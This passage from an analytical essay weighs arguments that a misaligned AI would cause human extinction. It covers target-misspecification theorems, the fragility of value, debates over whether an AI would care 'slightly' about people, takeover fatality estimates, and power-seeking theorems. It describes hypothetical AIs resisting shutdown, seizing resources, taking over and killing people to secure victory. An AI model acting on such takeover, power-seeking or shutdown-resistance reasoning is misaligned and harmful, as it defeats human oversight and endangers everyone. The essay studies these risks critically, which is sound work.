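Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only targets that ignore some attributes completely. Neth (2026) objected that a target might respond to every attribute and still be too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, found a condition under which such targets can also be catastrophic.

In the recommendation example, including an attribute in the target may not be enough to protect it. If the target gives revenue and quality ten times the weight of diversity and well-being, diversity and well-being end at 0.7 each, instead of the 0 they reach when the target omits them. If the four attributes shared 20 units, with each unit added to one taken from another, diversity and well-being would end at 0 even with nine tenths of the weight of revenue and quality, because every unit would still add more to the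 score if it went to revenue or quality.

Cross and colleagues also asked how accurate a target must be to rule out disaster. They call a target catastrophic if human value sinks to its lowest possible level as optimization power grows, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization. Their simplest model has finitely many outcomes, each with a human value between 0 and 1, and training limits the share of outcomes the target gets wrong. If people value some outcomes more than others but consider none perfect, a single error can make the target catastrophic. For example, two trains approach a junction, and people value the four switch settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. A target that agrees on the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1 leads a strong optimizer to crash the trains.

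If people consider some outcomes perfect, a target needs more errors to be catastrophic, because it has to undervalue all of those outcomes as well. With a thousand perfect outcomes, it takes 1,001 errors, provided that people distinguish at least three levels of value. The more outcomes people would be completely happy with, the more inaccuracy they can tolerate in the target.

These theorems show which targets could pass a test, but not how likely training is to produce one. In the railway example, training would have to get three settings exactly right and the crash as wrong as possible.

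*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the error of rewarding a means as if it were an end. Its theorem concerns an agent that can stay at an *instrumental goal*, a useful stage on the way to what people want, or go on to the *terminal goal*, which is what they want. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the terminal goal earns 1,000 points and each round takes 1,000 steps, for an average of one point per step. If the target mistakenly also gives 50 points for every step at the instrumental goal, the agent stays there forever and people never get what they wanted, even though reaching the terminal goal earns twenty times as much as a single step at the instrumental goal.

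Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general result for targets that score outcomes rather than actions. They compare acting at random with optimizing a random target. A humanoid robot with an untrained, random policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random scoring of its camera images might change the world beyond recognition. They count an agent's performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent's performance falls below that threshold unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount yields valuable outcomes, much as stopping the recommendation system at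 five each does.

This theorem depends more on counting than Theorem 1 does. In the scenarios Marklund and colleagues have in mind, the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing, and an optimizer with an arbitrary target almost always ends up in one of them. Someone who rejects P1 or P3 because of the measure could reject these assumptions for the same reason.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose replacing a single target with a large collection of specific requirements, which might limit the damage. They ask when a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet others it has never encountered. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it won't, because the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute without harming the others, but real requirements overlap. An AI that has to keep schools open, hospitals working and harvests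 plentiful can hardly remove the oxygen from the air, even if nobody listed oxygen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show how independent evaluation can provide evidence of alignment across the requirements that a collection represents. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want and when learning will extend to unseen ones.

### What remains without a measure

Theorem 1 doesn't use probabilities or shares of outcome space, so the puzzles about chords and cubes don't affect it. The best outcome for a target is the same however we describe the outcomes. The smallest cube from van Fraassen's factory is the smallest whether we measure by edge length or volume, and an attribute at its minimum is still at its minimum if we switch to its logarithm or its tenth power.

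The competition version therefore establishes that people die if a machine's score keeps rising as it gets more of the resources they need to live, if the machine can take all of those resources, if it continues until it has done so, and if people never add as much to the score as whatever would replace them.

Each "if" is a claim about the machine and the world it acts in. These claims all hold for the pi machine because its inventor described it that way. For a real AI system, someone would have to show that they hold, which an abstract model can't do. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that none of the papers on Goodhart's law it discusses, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, is directly concerned with finding models informative about extinction.

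If nobody can inspect the machine's target, we have to estimate how likely it is to be dangerous. That estimate needs a probability distribution over targets, as P3 did. It depends on how often the process that produces AI systems gives them targets that keep rewarding more resources, rather than targets like making fifteen widgets. The share of all arrangements of atoms that contains living people no longer matters.

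## What a target must contain for humans to survive

Both versions of the argument make an exception for targets that explicitly mention humans. In the competition version, even an AI that cared nothing for people would also have a reason to keep them if they were useful enough, because they die only if something else would add more to the score than they do.

### Humans as a means to something else

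Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would come to love humans, because humans are good at simplifying things. The AI company xAI similarly plans to build an AI that cares as much as possible about truth and curiosity, hoping it will want to keep people because they discover truths and are interesting. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer both ideas with the example of an AI that values symmetry, a goal that tempts readers less because it sounds less noble than truth.

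An AI that maximized symmetry could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical, even though humans already have matching left and right halves. Humans also make symmetrical objects, such as car wheels, but purpose-built factories could make more symmetrical objects than human civilization does. Even if humans scored best on the AI's odd notion of symmetry, the people alive today wouldn't be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI would do better to clone the most symmetrical person or engineer improved ones. It could also keep more of them if it stored them using fewer resources, as on a farm, instead of letting them move around freely.

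Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a symmetry-loving AI would keep people healthy and free only through a series of coincidences. But the steps don't each need separate luck if a single preference covers them all. An AI that wants the people now alive to get what they want, for example, has no use for clones or farms. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and infer that an AI has to care about people at least a little.

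Their argument assumes that something does the job better than humans and that the AI can get hold of it. They mention hens, for which humanity has found no cheaper substitute. Egg producers therefore keep hens alive in huge numbers, often in terrible conditions, and have bred them to lay faster. Horses did have a substitute, the automobile. Soares (2023) notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the number of horses fell dramatically after its invention, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like them.

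How long people would stay useful depends on what it takes to replace them. Suppose people do a job for 100 units of energy a year, a machine could do it for 99, and developing the machine would take 5,000 units. The machine would save one unit a year, so recovering the energy used to develop it would take 5,000 years. An AI that cares only about the next century would keep the people, while one that plans for a million years would replace them. The claim "almost never the most efficient" is therefore much better supported for a patient AI with advanced technology than for an AI that still relies on human electricians.

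Some goods have no substitute because the target defines them by their origin. A collector who wants a painting by Rembrandt won't accept a perfect copy, and an AI that wants the approval of living humans can't get it from a machine. Any living human fits that description, so the best outcomes for such a target may contain a great many humans, though the AI could breed them to approve of everything.

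Trade seems to offer humans a way to survive, because by Ricardo's law of comparative advantage two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates the law in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

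The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. It doesn't show that they earn enough to live on, or that Freedonia gains more from trading with them than from taking the land. After cars arrived, a horse's work was often worth less than its hay. Similarly, to survive by trade, people would have to use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what an AI values than the AI could produce with it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Soares adds that an AI able to rearrange atoms could turn its trading partners into better ones.

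In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) doubt that a superintelligence would keep people alive even as curiosities or historical relics. They argue that it could probably learn about the world without feeling anything like fascination, just as chess programs win without a will to win. If it did want fascinating minds to study, it could build better ones. If it wanted a record of its own history, a digital file describing where our atoms used to be might be enough.

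In the most plausible route to survival they know of, the AI keeps records of the people it has killed and sells a copy to distant aliens, who run digital versions of humans for purposes of their own. Whether or not that counts as survival, it reveals a gap in the clause "unless the target names humans". An AI whose own target has nothing to do with people could still preserve them if another agent's target does involve people and that agent can pay.

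### Fragile value

An AI can value humans for their own sake and still give them a bad future. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all of human morality except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want people to feel that they had made a discovery or found the perfect lover, whether or not they had. A third values everything humans value except conscious experience, and it fills the universe with real discoveries that nobody enjoys. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky argues that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value.

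Yudkowsky argues that the need to explore for good options would not bring boredom back, because an efficient optimizer explores only as long as exploring is worthwhile and then repeats the best option it has found.

In the recommendation system example, total value was a sum, so more revenue could make up for a ruined community. Yudkowsky thinks some human values, though not all, behave more like factors in a product, where a single zero makes the whole future worthless.

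Carlsmith mentions an objection by Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, that boredom and consciousness are quite specific things to leave out, and that a target could differ slightly from human values in many other ways. But he also quotes Yudkowsky's more general claim that if 1,000 bytes of code specified worthwhile happiness exactly, small mutations in the code would make the resulting value fall rapidly.

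Carlsmith considers the claim that any small difference in values is disastrous once somebody optimizes hard enough. He tests it by applying it to people. Some of his friends would be content with one perfect experience repeated forever, or with bliss inside a machine that simulates a life. If the claim is true, a future run by these friends would be almost worthless to Yudkowsky. The same reasoning applies to two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure, and even to one person before and after reading a book that changes her a little, which would mean she could trust the future only to her present self.

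Nobody holds that view, which Carlsmith takes as a reason to doubt the abstract argument. He thinks that a great many humans, given control of the future, would create a far better one than a future full of paperclips. One could reply that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If humans can safely differ in their values, some differences are harmless, and we would need to know which ones before condemning every AI whose values are slightly off.

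Yudkowsky's claim also involves counting possible minds, and the result again depends on the measure used. A critic objected on these grounds when he referred to "the vast majority" of possible minds, in a comment thread that opens with the question *What is human morals and metamorals?* Yudkowsky's own estimates in that thread depend on how a mind comes about. He gave a naturally evolved alien species a medium chance of having something like human boredom, and a paperclip maximizer that had improved its own code a low chance.

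Humans can survive in a world that repeats the same perfect day forever, just as they can in a world where people lie contentedly on the ground. The fragility of value is therefore a reason to expect bad futures more than a reason to expect extinction.

Even for a good future, the target doesn't need to contain a complete list of human values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose goal refers to humans and whatever they are trying to do, leaving the AI to work out the list itself. They consider building such an AI too hard for present methods but possible in principle, and they think it matters more that an AI let people correct its mistakes.

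### The price of leaving people alone

How much an AI has to care about people depends on what it gives up by sparing them. The cost of sunlight is easy to work out. The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun about 150 billion metres. Dividing the area of the Earth's disc by the area of a sphere at that distance gives

(6.4 × 10^6)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

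so the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. People need far less than that for their own bodies. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky points out, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes more, because crops capture only a little of the light that falls on them.

In a simple model, the AI's score is the share of resources it keeps for its own purposes, plus a bonus w if humans survive. If sparing humans takes a share c of the resources, the AI scores 1 − c + w by sparing them and 1 by killing them, so it spares them when w is greater than c. If c is 4.5 × 10^-10, a bonus of one in a billion is enough, but one in ten billion is not.

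This model assumes the AI gets its whole bonus as soon as people survive. Other forms of concern give different results even with the same weight. The results below use a weight of one in a billion, and h is the share of resources that goes to humans.

| Form of concern | AI's score | Share that humans get |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus for survival | 1 − h + w if humans survive | 4.5 × 10^-10, just enough |
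| Proportional to resources | 1 − h + w × h | nothing |
| Diminishing returns | 1 − h + w × ln(h) | 10^-9, about twice what Earth gets now |

In the proportional case, each unit of resources given to humans adds a billionth of what it would add to the AI's score elsewhere, so the AI gives them nothing. With diminishing returns, the first units add so much that the AI always gives some, and the best share to give equals the weight on helping humans. A fixed bonus for human survival keeps people alive but gives the AI no reason to provide anything more.

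Yudkowsky and Soares warn that giving an AI some humanlike values isn't the same as giving it all human values at a low weight. In the second case, the AI would act on human values once it had satisfied its other values. An AI with only a few humanlike preferences may never do anything that people would want.

### The dispute over slight kindness

Soares wrote his 2023 post to explain why an AI entirely indifferent to people would destroy them. Like Yudkowsky in the Bankless Q&A, he pointed to the energy available on the Earth's surface, in his case the energy stored in plants and animals. He estimated from memory that the living matter on a square metre holds about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls there in a day. By that estimate, burning all life on Earth would release about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The whole Sun gives off that much in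 less than half a thousandth of a second.

The AI could use both the biosphere and the Sun, and it could kill people without touching them. If it enclosed the Sun in a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light, the Earth would freeze. Soares added that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, and that killing them would be easier than monitoring them forever.

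The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should have used numbers. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Policing them would also take few of a powerful AI's resources. Almost any preference about humans would outweigh amounts that small, so the important question is whether the AI cares even slightly about humans surviving, for or against. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on helping aliens, on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist.

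He argued for slight kindness at greater length under another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, defining kindness as respect for the preferences of whatever weak creatures exist. He argued that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we can study, would collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. He also expects an AI to have many messy preferences, with many chances for kindness to be among them, and sees hardly any pressure against a trace of kindness that takes almost no resources. He concluded that one could argue for a chance of slight kindness as low as about 50%, but not for one near zero.

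Soares doubted that humans are kind in this sense. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about people might spend its resources on something close to human that it liked better. Christiano answered that ordinarily, if creatures dislike the help they are offered, a kind person tries a different kind of help. He added that respecting someone's preferences usually includes leaving them some control over their own lives.

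Another participant pointed out that kindness to individuals needn't extend to their species. He hated factory farming and wished chickens well, but a future without chickens wouldn't bother him. An AI with the same attitude toward people might let everyone live out their lives in comfort but prevent any more births, which would make humanity extinct in little more than a century.

An AI might also lose its kindness as it reflects on its values. One critic of Christiano expected careful reflection to replace any special concern for creatures that happen to exist already with a preference for better ones that could exist instead. Someone else replied that an AI with a trace of kindness would avoid any process of reflection that it could foresee ending in a horrifying result. The critic answered that the result would horrify us but not the AI.

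*Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay by Carlsmith, describes the same difference in terms of what an AI values. If an AI optimizes for some ideal arrangement of matter, it will take apart existing people, because they almost never match the ideal. Ordinary niceness keeps people from killing strangers, even strangers with different goals. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky considers this trait peculiar to humans, or at most to evolved creatures. Soares similarly argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human niceness is full of accidental details that would be different in a very different mind. Both claims are about where an AI's concern for people would come from, which depends on training.

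A small weight can also be negative. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting the weak shouldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano replied that he found such preferences plausible and objected only to the claim that AI wouldn't care either way. In the simple model, any negative w makes the AI kill people even if sparing them takes no resources. An AI that enjoys their suffering could do worse, since it might keep them alive to make them suffer.

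Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on sunlight responds to a different argument, made by some advocates of rapid AI development, that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky replied that the billionaire Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, won't give you $77, although $77 is as small a part of his fortune as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford to give you the money, but he would have to want to. This is a convincing reply to people who rely on size alone. It doesn't address Christiano, who expects an AI to want to spare people, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that his conclusion is about superintelligences that don't care.

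One argument in the essay bears on slight kindness. Even if Arnault gave away his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts. He could buy far more than 2.2 billion different things for $77, so your chance of receiving a gift would be small. This argument assumes that the AI is no more likely to care about humans than about anything else on an enormous list. But humans will build the AI, and the texts it learns from are full of people. Arnault is more likely to give $77 to someone he knows than to a person picked at random from the whole world.

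Yudkowsky also has to explain why the AI would want all the sunlight. If gradient descent produces a utility function with a hundred pieces, he writes, at least one piece will probably gain from every extra bit of energy. Christiano relies on the same idea when he argues that messy preferences will probably include some kindness. The two conclusions are compatible, since an AI could want every bit of energy except the little that keeps people alive. But many possible preferences can use more energy, whereas a preference that protects people has to be about them or a wider group that includes them.

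Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that "Caring about us in the right way is a narrow target." They granted, for the sake of argument, an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", and they listed ways this could go wrong:

- It grants every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction.
- It gives people separate supplies of energy and lets them ruin their own minds with badly chosen wishes.
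- It fixes the values of the 2020s in place for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts almost all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It scans everyone's brain into a simulation, where the first person to master the system rules forever.

They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Everyone dies in the first case. In the second and third, people are alive but badly off. Whether anyone survives in the last depends on whether a scanned brain counts as a living human. The list gives much better support for the claim that few forms of slight concern lead to a wonderful future than for the claim that slight concern leads to extinction, because many ways of getting human wishes wrong still leave some people alive.

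The dispute is partly about what counts as survival. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but he didn't count a world of improved copies of humans as one where the AI "doesn't kill us". If Christiano counts some of those worlds as survival, the two can expect nearly the same future yet give very different chances of extinction.

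To prove that a misaligned AI would almost certainly kill everyone in its final use of resources, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show, rather than assume, that a typical AI would be indifferent enough. Its concern for living people would have to fall below about a billionth, or take a form that gives people nothing. Christiano has to show that slight concern is common, that it attaches to the people who exist, and that it survives the AI's reflection on its own values. Even if he succeeds, concern that small protects people only where sparing them takes very few of the AI's resources.

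### When sparing people is expensive

An AI could lose far more by sparing people while it is still taking control. Christiano considers a war between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If all AI systems delay their expansion by a few days, they lose almost nothing in the long run, but a system that delays alone may lose everything. A weak AI might also kill people because it can't otherwise be sure of defeating them.

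In the simple model, the AI must give human survival much more weight if killing people would help it win. Suppose that killing everyone would raise its chance of winning from 98% to 99%, that winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and that people survive if the AI spares them, whether it wins or loses. If w is the weight it gives to their survival, sparing them has an expected score of 0.98 + w and killing them has 0.99. The AI therefore spares them only if w is more than 0.01, which is about 22 million times the weight at which it would leave them their sunlight.

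An AI's impatience has a similar effect, because it makes any delay a larger loss. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. A patient AI would lose well under a billionth of what it will eventually have. But if an AI values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of its future by about one part in 1,200.

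| What sparing people requires of the AI | Weight on survival needed |
|---|---|
| Leaving the Earth its share of sunlight | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Delaying expansion by a month, if the AI is patient | less than 1 in a billion |
| Delaying expansion by a month, if it discounts by 1% a year | about 1 in 1,200 |
| Giving up one percentage point of its chance of winning | 1 in 100 |

Greenblatt's estimates all assume that misaligned AI has taken over, and he calls the whole topic very speculative. He puts the chance that the AI cares slightly about keeping humans alive, or has outside reasons to do so, at about 85%, and the chance that this isn't enough at about 20%. It might not be enough because the AI is impatient, because several AIs are racing each other, or because the AI never acts on such a small priority. These motives would then protect people from industrial expansion about 0.85 × 0.8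 = 68% of the time. After further adjustments, including for the chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, he arrives at a 15% chance that expansion causes extinction. Adding the chance that the AI actively wants people dead, and deaths during the takeover itself, brings the chance of extinction to about 25%. He expects about half of all people to die.

The result depends heavily on the first number, the chance of even slight concern. A commenter on Greenblatt's post put it at no more than 10–15%. If it is 12% instead of 85% and nothing else changes, slight concern protects people from expansion only about 10% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares are presumably closer to the commenter, since they write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that extinction is "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

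The takeover estimates depend more on how powerful the AI is when it acts than on how often AI systems care slightly about people. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any war between AI systems short. If so, the AI has less to gain by killing people to win, and slight concern for them might be enough to keep them alive. A weaker AI with many rivals has more reason to kill, though Greenblatt notes that it might also spare people while it still needs them as allies.

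## Counting goals instead of outcomes

Greenblatt's 85% and his commenter's 10–15% are guesses about how often AI systems would have a certain kind of target. P3 likewise claims that, across the targets a machine might have, the best outcome is survivable no more often than chance would make it. Philosophers and computer scientists who examine this claim usually call the targets "goals", "desires" or "reward functions", and some have tried to count these directly instead of counting arrangements of atoms.

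### From targets to outcomes

If a machine always reaches the outcome that ranks highest under its target, a distribution over targets determines a distribution over outcomes. An outcome's probability is the share of many randomly drawn targets under which it ranks highest. The chance of human survival is the sum of these probabilities over all outcomes that humans survive.

Suppose there are ten outcomes and humans survive in one of them. A target gives each outcome a number, and we choose the ten numbers by spinning the same wheel ten times. No outcome has an advantage, so each has a one in ten chance of getting the highest number, and humans survive 10% of the time. Counting the outcomes and giving them equal weight also gives 10%.

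The values marked on the wheel don't matter, as long as ties almost never happen. The spins don't have to be independent either, provided that swapping the labels of any two outcomes leaves every pattern of values as likely as before. This symmetry brings us back to the uniform-volume picture, and anyone who doubts that outcomes deserve equal weight can doubt the symmetry for the same reasons.

Without the symmetry, the chance of survival can be anything. If nine targets in ten rank the survivable outcome first, the chance is 90%. Even a mild asymmetry can change it substantially. Suppose the ten numbers come from bell curves with the same average, but the curve for the survivable outcome is twice as wide as the others. That outcome then comes first about 24% of the time, compared with about 2% if its curve is half as wide as the others. A wide curve would describe machines that tend to care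 strongly about people, whether for or against them.

The number of outcomes was also a choice. Suppose we split the one survivable outcome into ten, according to which of ten cities is the largest in the year 2200. Humans now survive in ten of nineteen outcomes. If we treat all nineteen as equally likely, the chance of survival rises to 10/19, or 53%, although nothing about the world or the machine has changed. Splitting each of the nine lethal outcomes into ten as well brings the chance back to 10/100, or 10%.

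The principle of indifference has the same weakness, but the error is easier to see with targets. Nineteen separate spins make the value of a world where Lagos is the largest city independent of the value of an otherwise identical world where Tokyo is. Hardly any machine would have such a target. If the machine doesn't care about cities at all, the ten versions have the same value, and the chance of survival is 10% again. If it cares a little, the chance is somewhere between 10% and the result of nineteen separate spins.

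If a defender of counting insisted on the finest possible description of the world, nearly all the goals counted would be ones that no machine could have. A world of a hundred switches has about 10^30 settings, and a symmetric draw gives each setting its own number. All the computers on Earth together could not store that table. At the level of atoms, the tables would be far longer, and nearly all of them would be just as patternless.

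### Rearranging the values

The computer scientist Alexander Turner found a way to count targets without first choosing a distribution over them. He and four co-authors, including Critch and Shah, published the first theorems in 2021. Turner and Tadepalli extended them in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and used the video game Pac-Man to explain the idea.

Suppose the game can end in three ways: Pac-Man runs into a ghost and dies, survives and reaches an apple, or survives and reaches a cherry. Take any goal, such as one that gives these endings the values 10, 5 and 0. We can assign the same three values to the endings in six ways.

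| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

The six rearrangements make up the *orbit* of the target. In four of them, Pac-Man does best by staying alive. The same is true of any three distinct values, so staying alive is best in two thirds of every such orbit.

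The general proof works by swapping values between outcomes. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. If a target's best outcome is in A, swapping that outcome's value with the value of one in B gives a new target whose best outcome is in B. Suppose there are n suitable swaps, and they never produce the same target twice. Then each orbit contains at least n times as many targets with their best outcome in B as targets with their best outcome in A.

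In the example with one survivable outcome and nine lethal ones, nine tenths of every orbit without ties favours a lethal outcome. This is stronger than the result from spinning a wheel, because it shows that no set of values is safe in every arrangement. But it depends just as much on how we split up the outcomes. If we split the survivable outcome into ten, ten nineteenths of each orbit favours survival.

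Turner's own theorems are about an agent's options and don't include humans. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an example from the 2021 paper in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. It can never return to its starting point. Within each room the agent can move among several places, but once shut down it stays shut down. For every target, at least as many members of its orbit favour the right-hand room, which has the most options, as favour shutdown. Turner and his co-authors define an agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average over many targets. States with more options have more power for most rearrangements.

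Turner and his co-authors then conjectured that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. Neither claim is part of the theorems. Thorstad calls this *premise shifting*. A machine that resists shutdown may be harder to stop if it is already harming people, but its resistance doesn't show that its goal is harmful, since a machine with the goal of saving whales would also have a reason to stay switched on.

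### Machines that do not maximize

The orbit results don't require the machine to reach its best outcome. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-maker *retargetable* from A to B if rearranging its settings turns every case in which it favours A into one in which it favours B. The settings can be a list of values or something else, such as the position of a dial. One of their examples is a device with a dial numbered from 1 to 6. It picks the ghost at 1 and a fruit at any other number, so five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive. A device that picks the ghost at every setting is not retargetable.

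The result covers any decision-maker whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. Even an agent that always picks the ending with the lowest value avoids the ghost in four of the six rows. An agent that picks at random among the endings worth at least 5 dies exactly as often as the maximizer. The ghost is worth at least 5 in four rows, and the agent picks it half the time in each, so it dies in 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3 of cases. As in the example with the switches, the optimizer's strength makes no difference to the average over all the rearrangements, so settling for "good enough" does not by itself avoid the result.

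The prediction also depends on what the target assigns values to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player can start by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose every first move except down is fatal. If the target assigns values to first moves, four fifths of each orbit leads to one of the other moves, and the player dies. If it assigns values to what the screen shows much later, most of each orbit leads to going down and surviving, because a living player can reach many more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second case more worrying in a real AI, but also more useful, because people want machines that can bring about distant results.

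Retargeting also works only if the machine is capable enough. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so rearranging the rewards could not make it leave. Later algorithms explore much more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and that most reward settings will then produce agents that seek power. They caution that a reward function does not necessarily describe the trained agent's goals.

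### Targets weighted by simplicity

Patternless tables are useless as targets, so a defender of counting might give more weight to simple targets. The standard method is to write each target as a computer program and halve its weight for every extra bit of length. A target that takes 50 bits then has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 60.

The swapping argument still works, but it proves much less. Take any program for a target that favours survival, and add instructions that exchange the survivable outcomes with lethal ones before calculating the score. If those instructions take k bits, the new target has at least 1/2^k of the weight of the old one. So the targets that favour lethal outcomes have together at least 1/2^k of the weight of those that favour survival. If we ignore ties, the two weights add up to one, which gives

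chance of a lethal best outcome ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + 2^k)

| Bits needed for the exchange | Chance of a lethal best outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least 1 in 2 |
| 3 | at least 1 in 9 |
| 10 | at least 1 in 1,025 |
| 20 | at least about 1 in a million |

The bound is compatible with humans surviving in 99.9% of cases, so it cannot support the conclusion that they almost never survive. A one-in-a-thousand risk that everyone dies would still be well worth preventing.

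Under this weighting, using more exchanges barely improves the bound, even though there are so many lethal outcomes, because the program also has to specify which exchange to make. Choosing one of a billion possible exchanges takes about 30 bits, which reduces the weight of each new target by a factor of about a billion. Together, the billion targets have roughly the same weight as the target from a single exchange.

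The true share of dangerous targets could still be far above the bound, which counts only those made by altering a safe one. For example, "Calculate as many digits of pi as possible" is a short program that doesn't have to be built from a safe target. Ruining a world is also easier to describe than repairing one. A short instruction to exchange each outcome with one 500 degrees hotter or colder makes any survivable outcome lethal. Changing the temperature of a typical lethal outcome would not make it survivable, because the air, water and food would still be wrong. So the defender has some reason to expect more simple targets with lethal best outcomes than with survivable ones. We would have to look at the simple targets themselves to say how many more, and the answer would depend on the programming language. For example, a language with a one-word command for "keep humans alive" would make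 safe targets very simple.

### Similar outcomes, similar values

To press the point about splitting, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Every state in Dreamland is harmless, because the agent only counts sheep there. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner's theorem then implies that at least as many members of every orbit favour entering Dreamland as favour either room.

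A defender who accepts this result must also accept that we could easily make AI systems safe by building them a Dreamland. The more natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see that one state of counting sheep is much like another. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but points out that it gives up counting states. If a thousand harmless states can count as one, then the thousand states outside shutdown might also count as only a few, depending on what the agent cares about.

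I think Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't determine which differences matter to a machine. But taking similarity into account doesn't necessarily make people safer. Suppose a machine has three options. It can leave people alone, in which case the world's computers calculate ten digits of pi. It can replace people with processors, which calculate a thousand digits. Or it can destroy everything, including people, so that no digits are calculated. If the values of the three options were independent, leaving people alone would be best one time in three. Suppose instead that half of all possible machines have the goal of calculating as many digits as possible, and the other half as few as possible. The first half replace people and the second half destroy everything, so people never survive, though they would if the machine's goal were about ten digits.

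People do badly in this example because leaving them alone is in the middle of the scale, and both kinds of machine produce outcomes at an extreme. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem has a similar basis. Competition for resources and optimization toward extremes can therefore make targets that treat similar outcomes alike worse for humans than random targets, regardless of how many outcomes are lethal.

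### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if its desires were random. He doubts they would be, but grants the assumption for the sake of argument. He gives every way the world could turn out a value for how well it would satisfy the agent, and makes three assumptions about our uncertainty over these values. The first is that we expect every world to have the same value. The second is that each value is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as the same amount below it. The third is that learning one world's value gives us no information about the others.

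His worlds are detailed enough to include what the agent itself does, so an agent might prefer not to interrupt its calculation of pi to take over the Earth, even if the takeover would lead to more digits later. Many proposed targets apply only to the final state of the world, but once a target can apply to whole histories, any available act can be the best one. We only have to give a high value to every history in which the agent performs that act and a low value to the rest. For example, a machine that wanted only to stand still from now on would pursue that target perfectly by doing nothing. Knowing that a machine has some target and pursues it well therefore doesn't let us rule out any behaviour.

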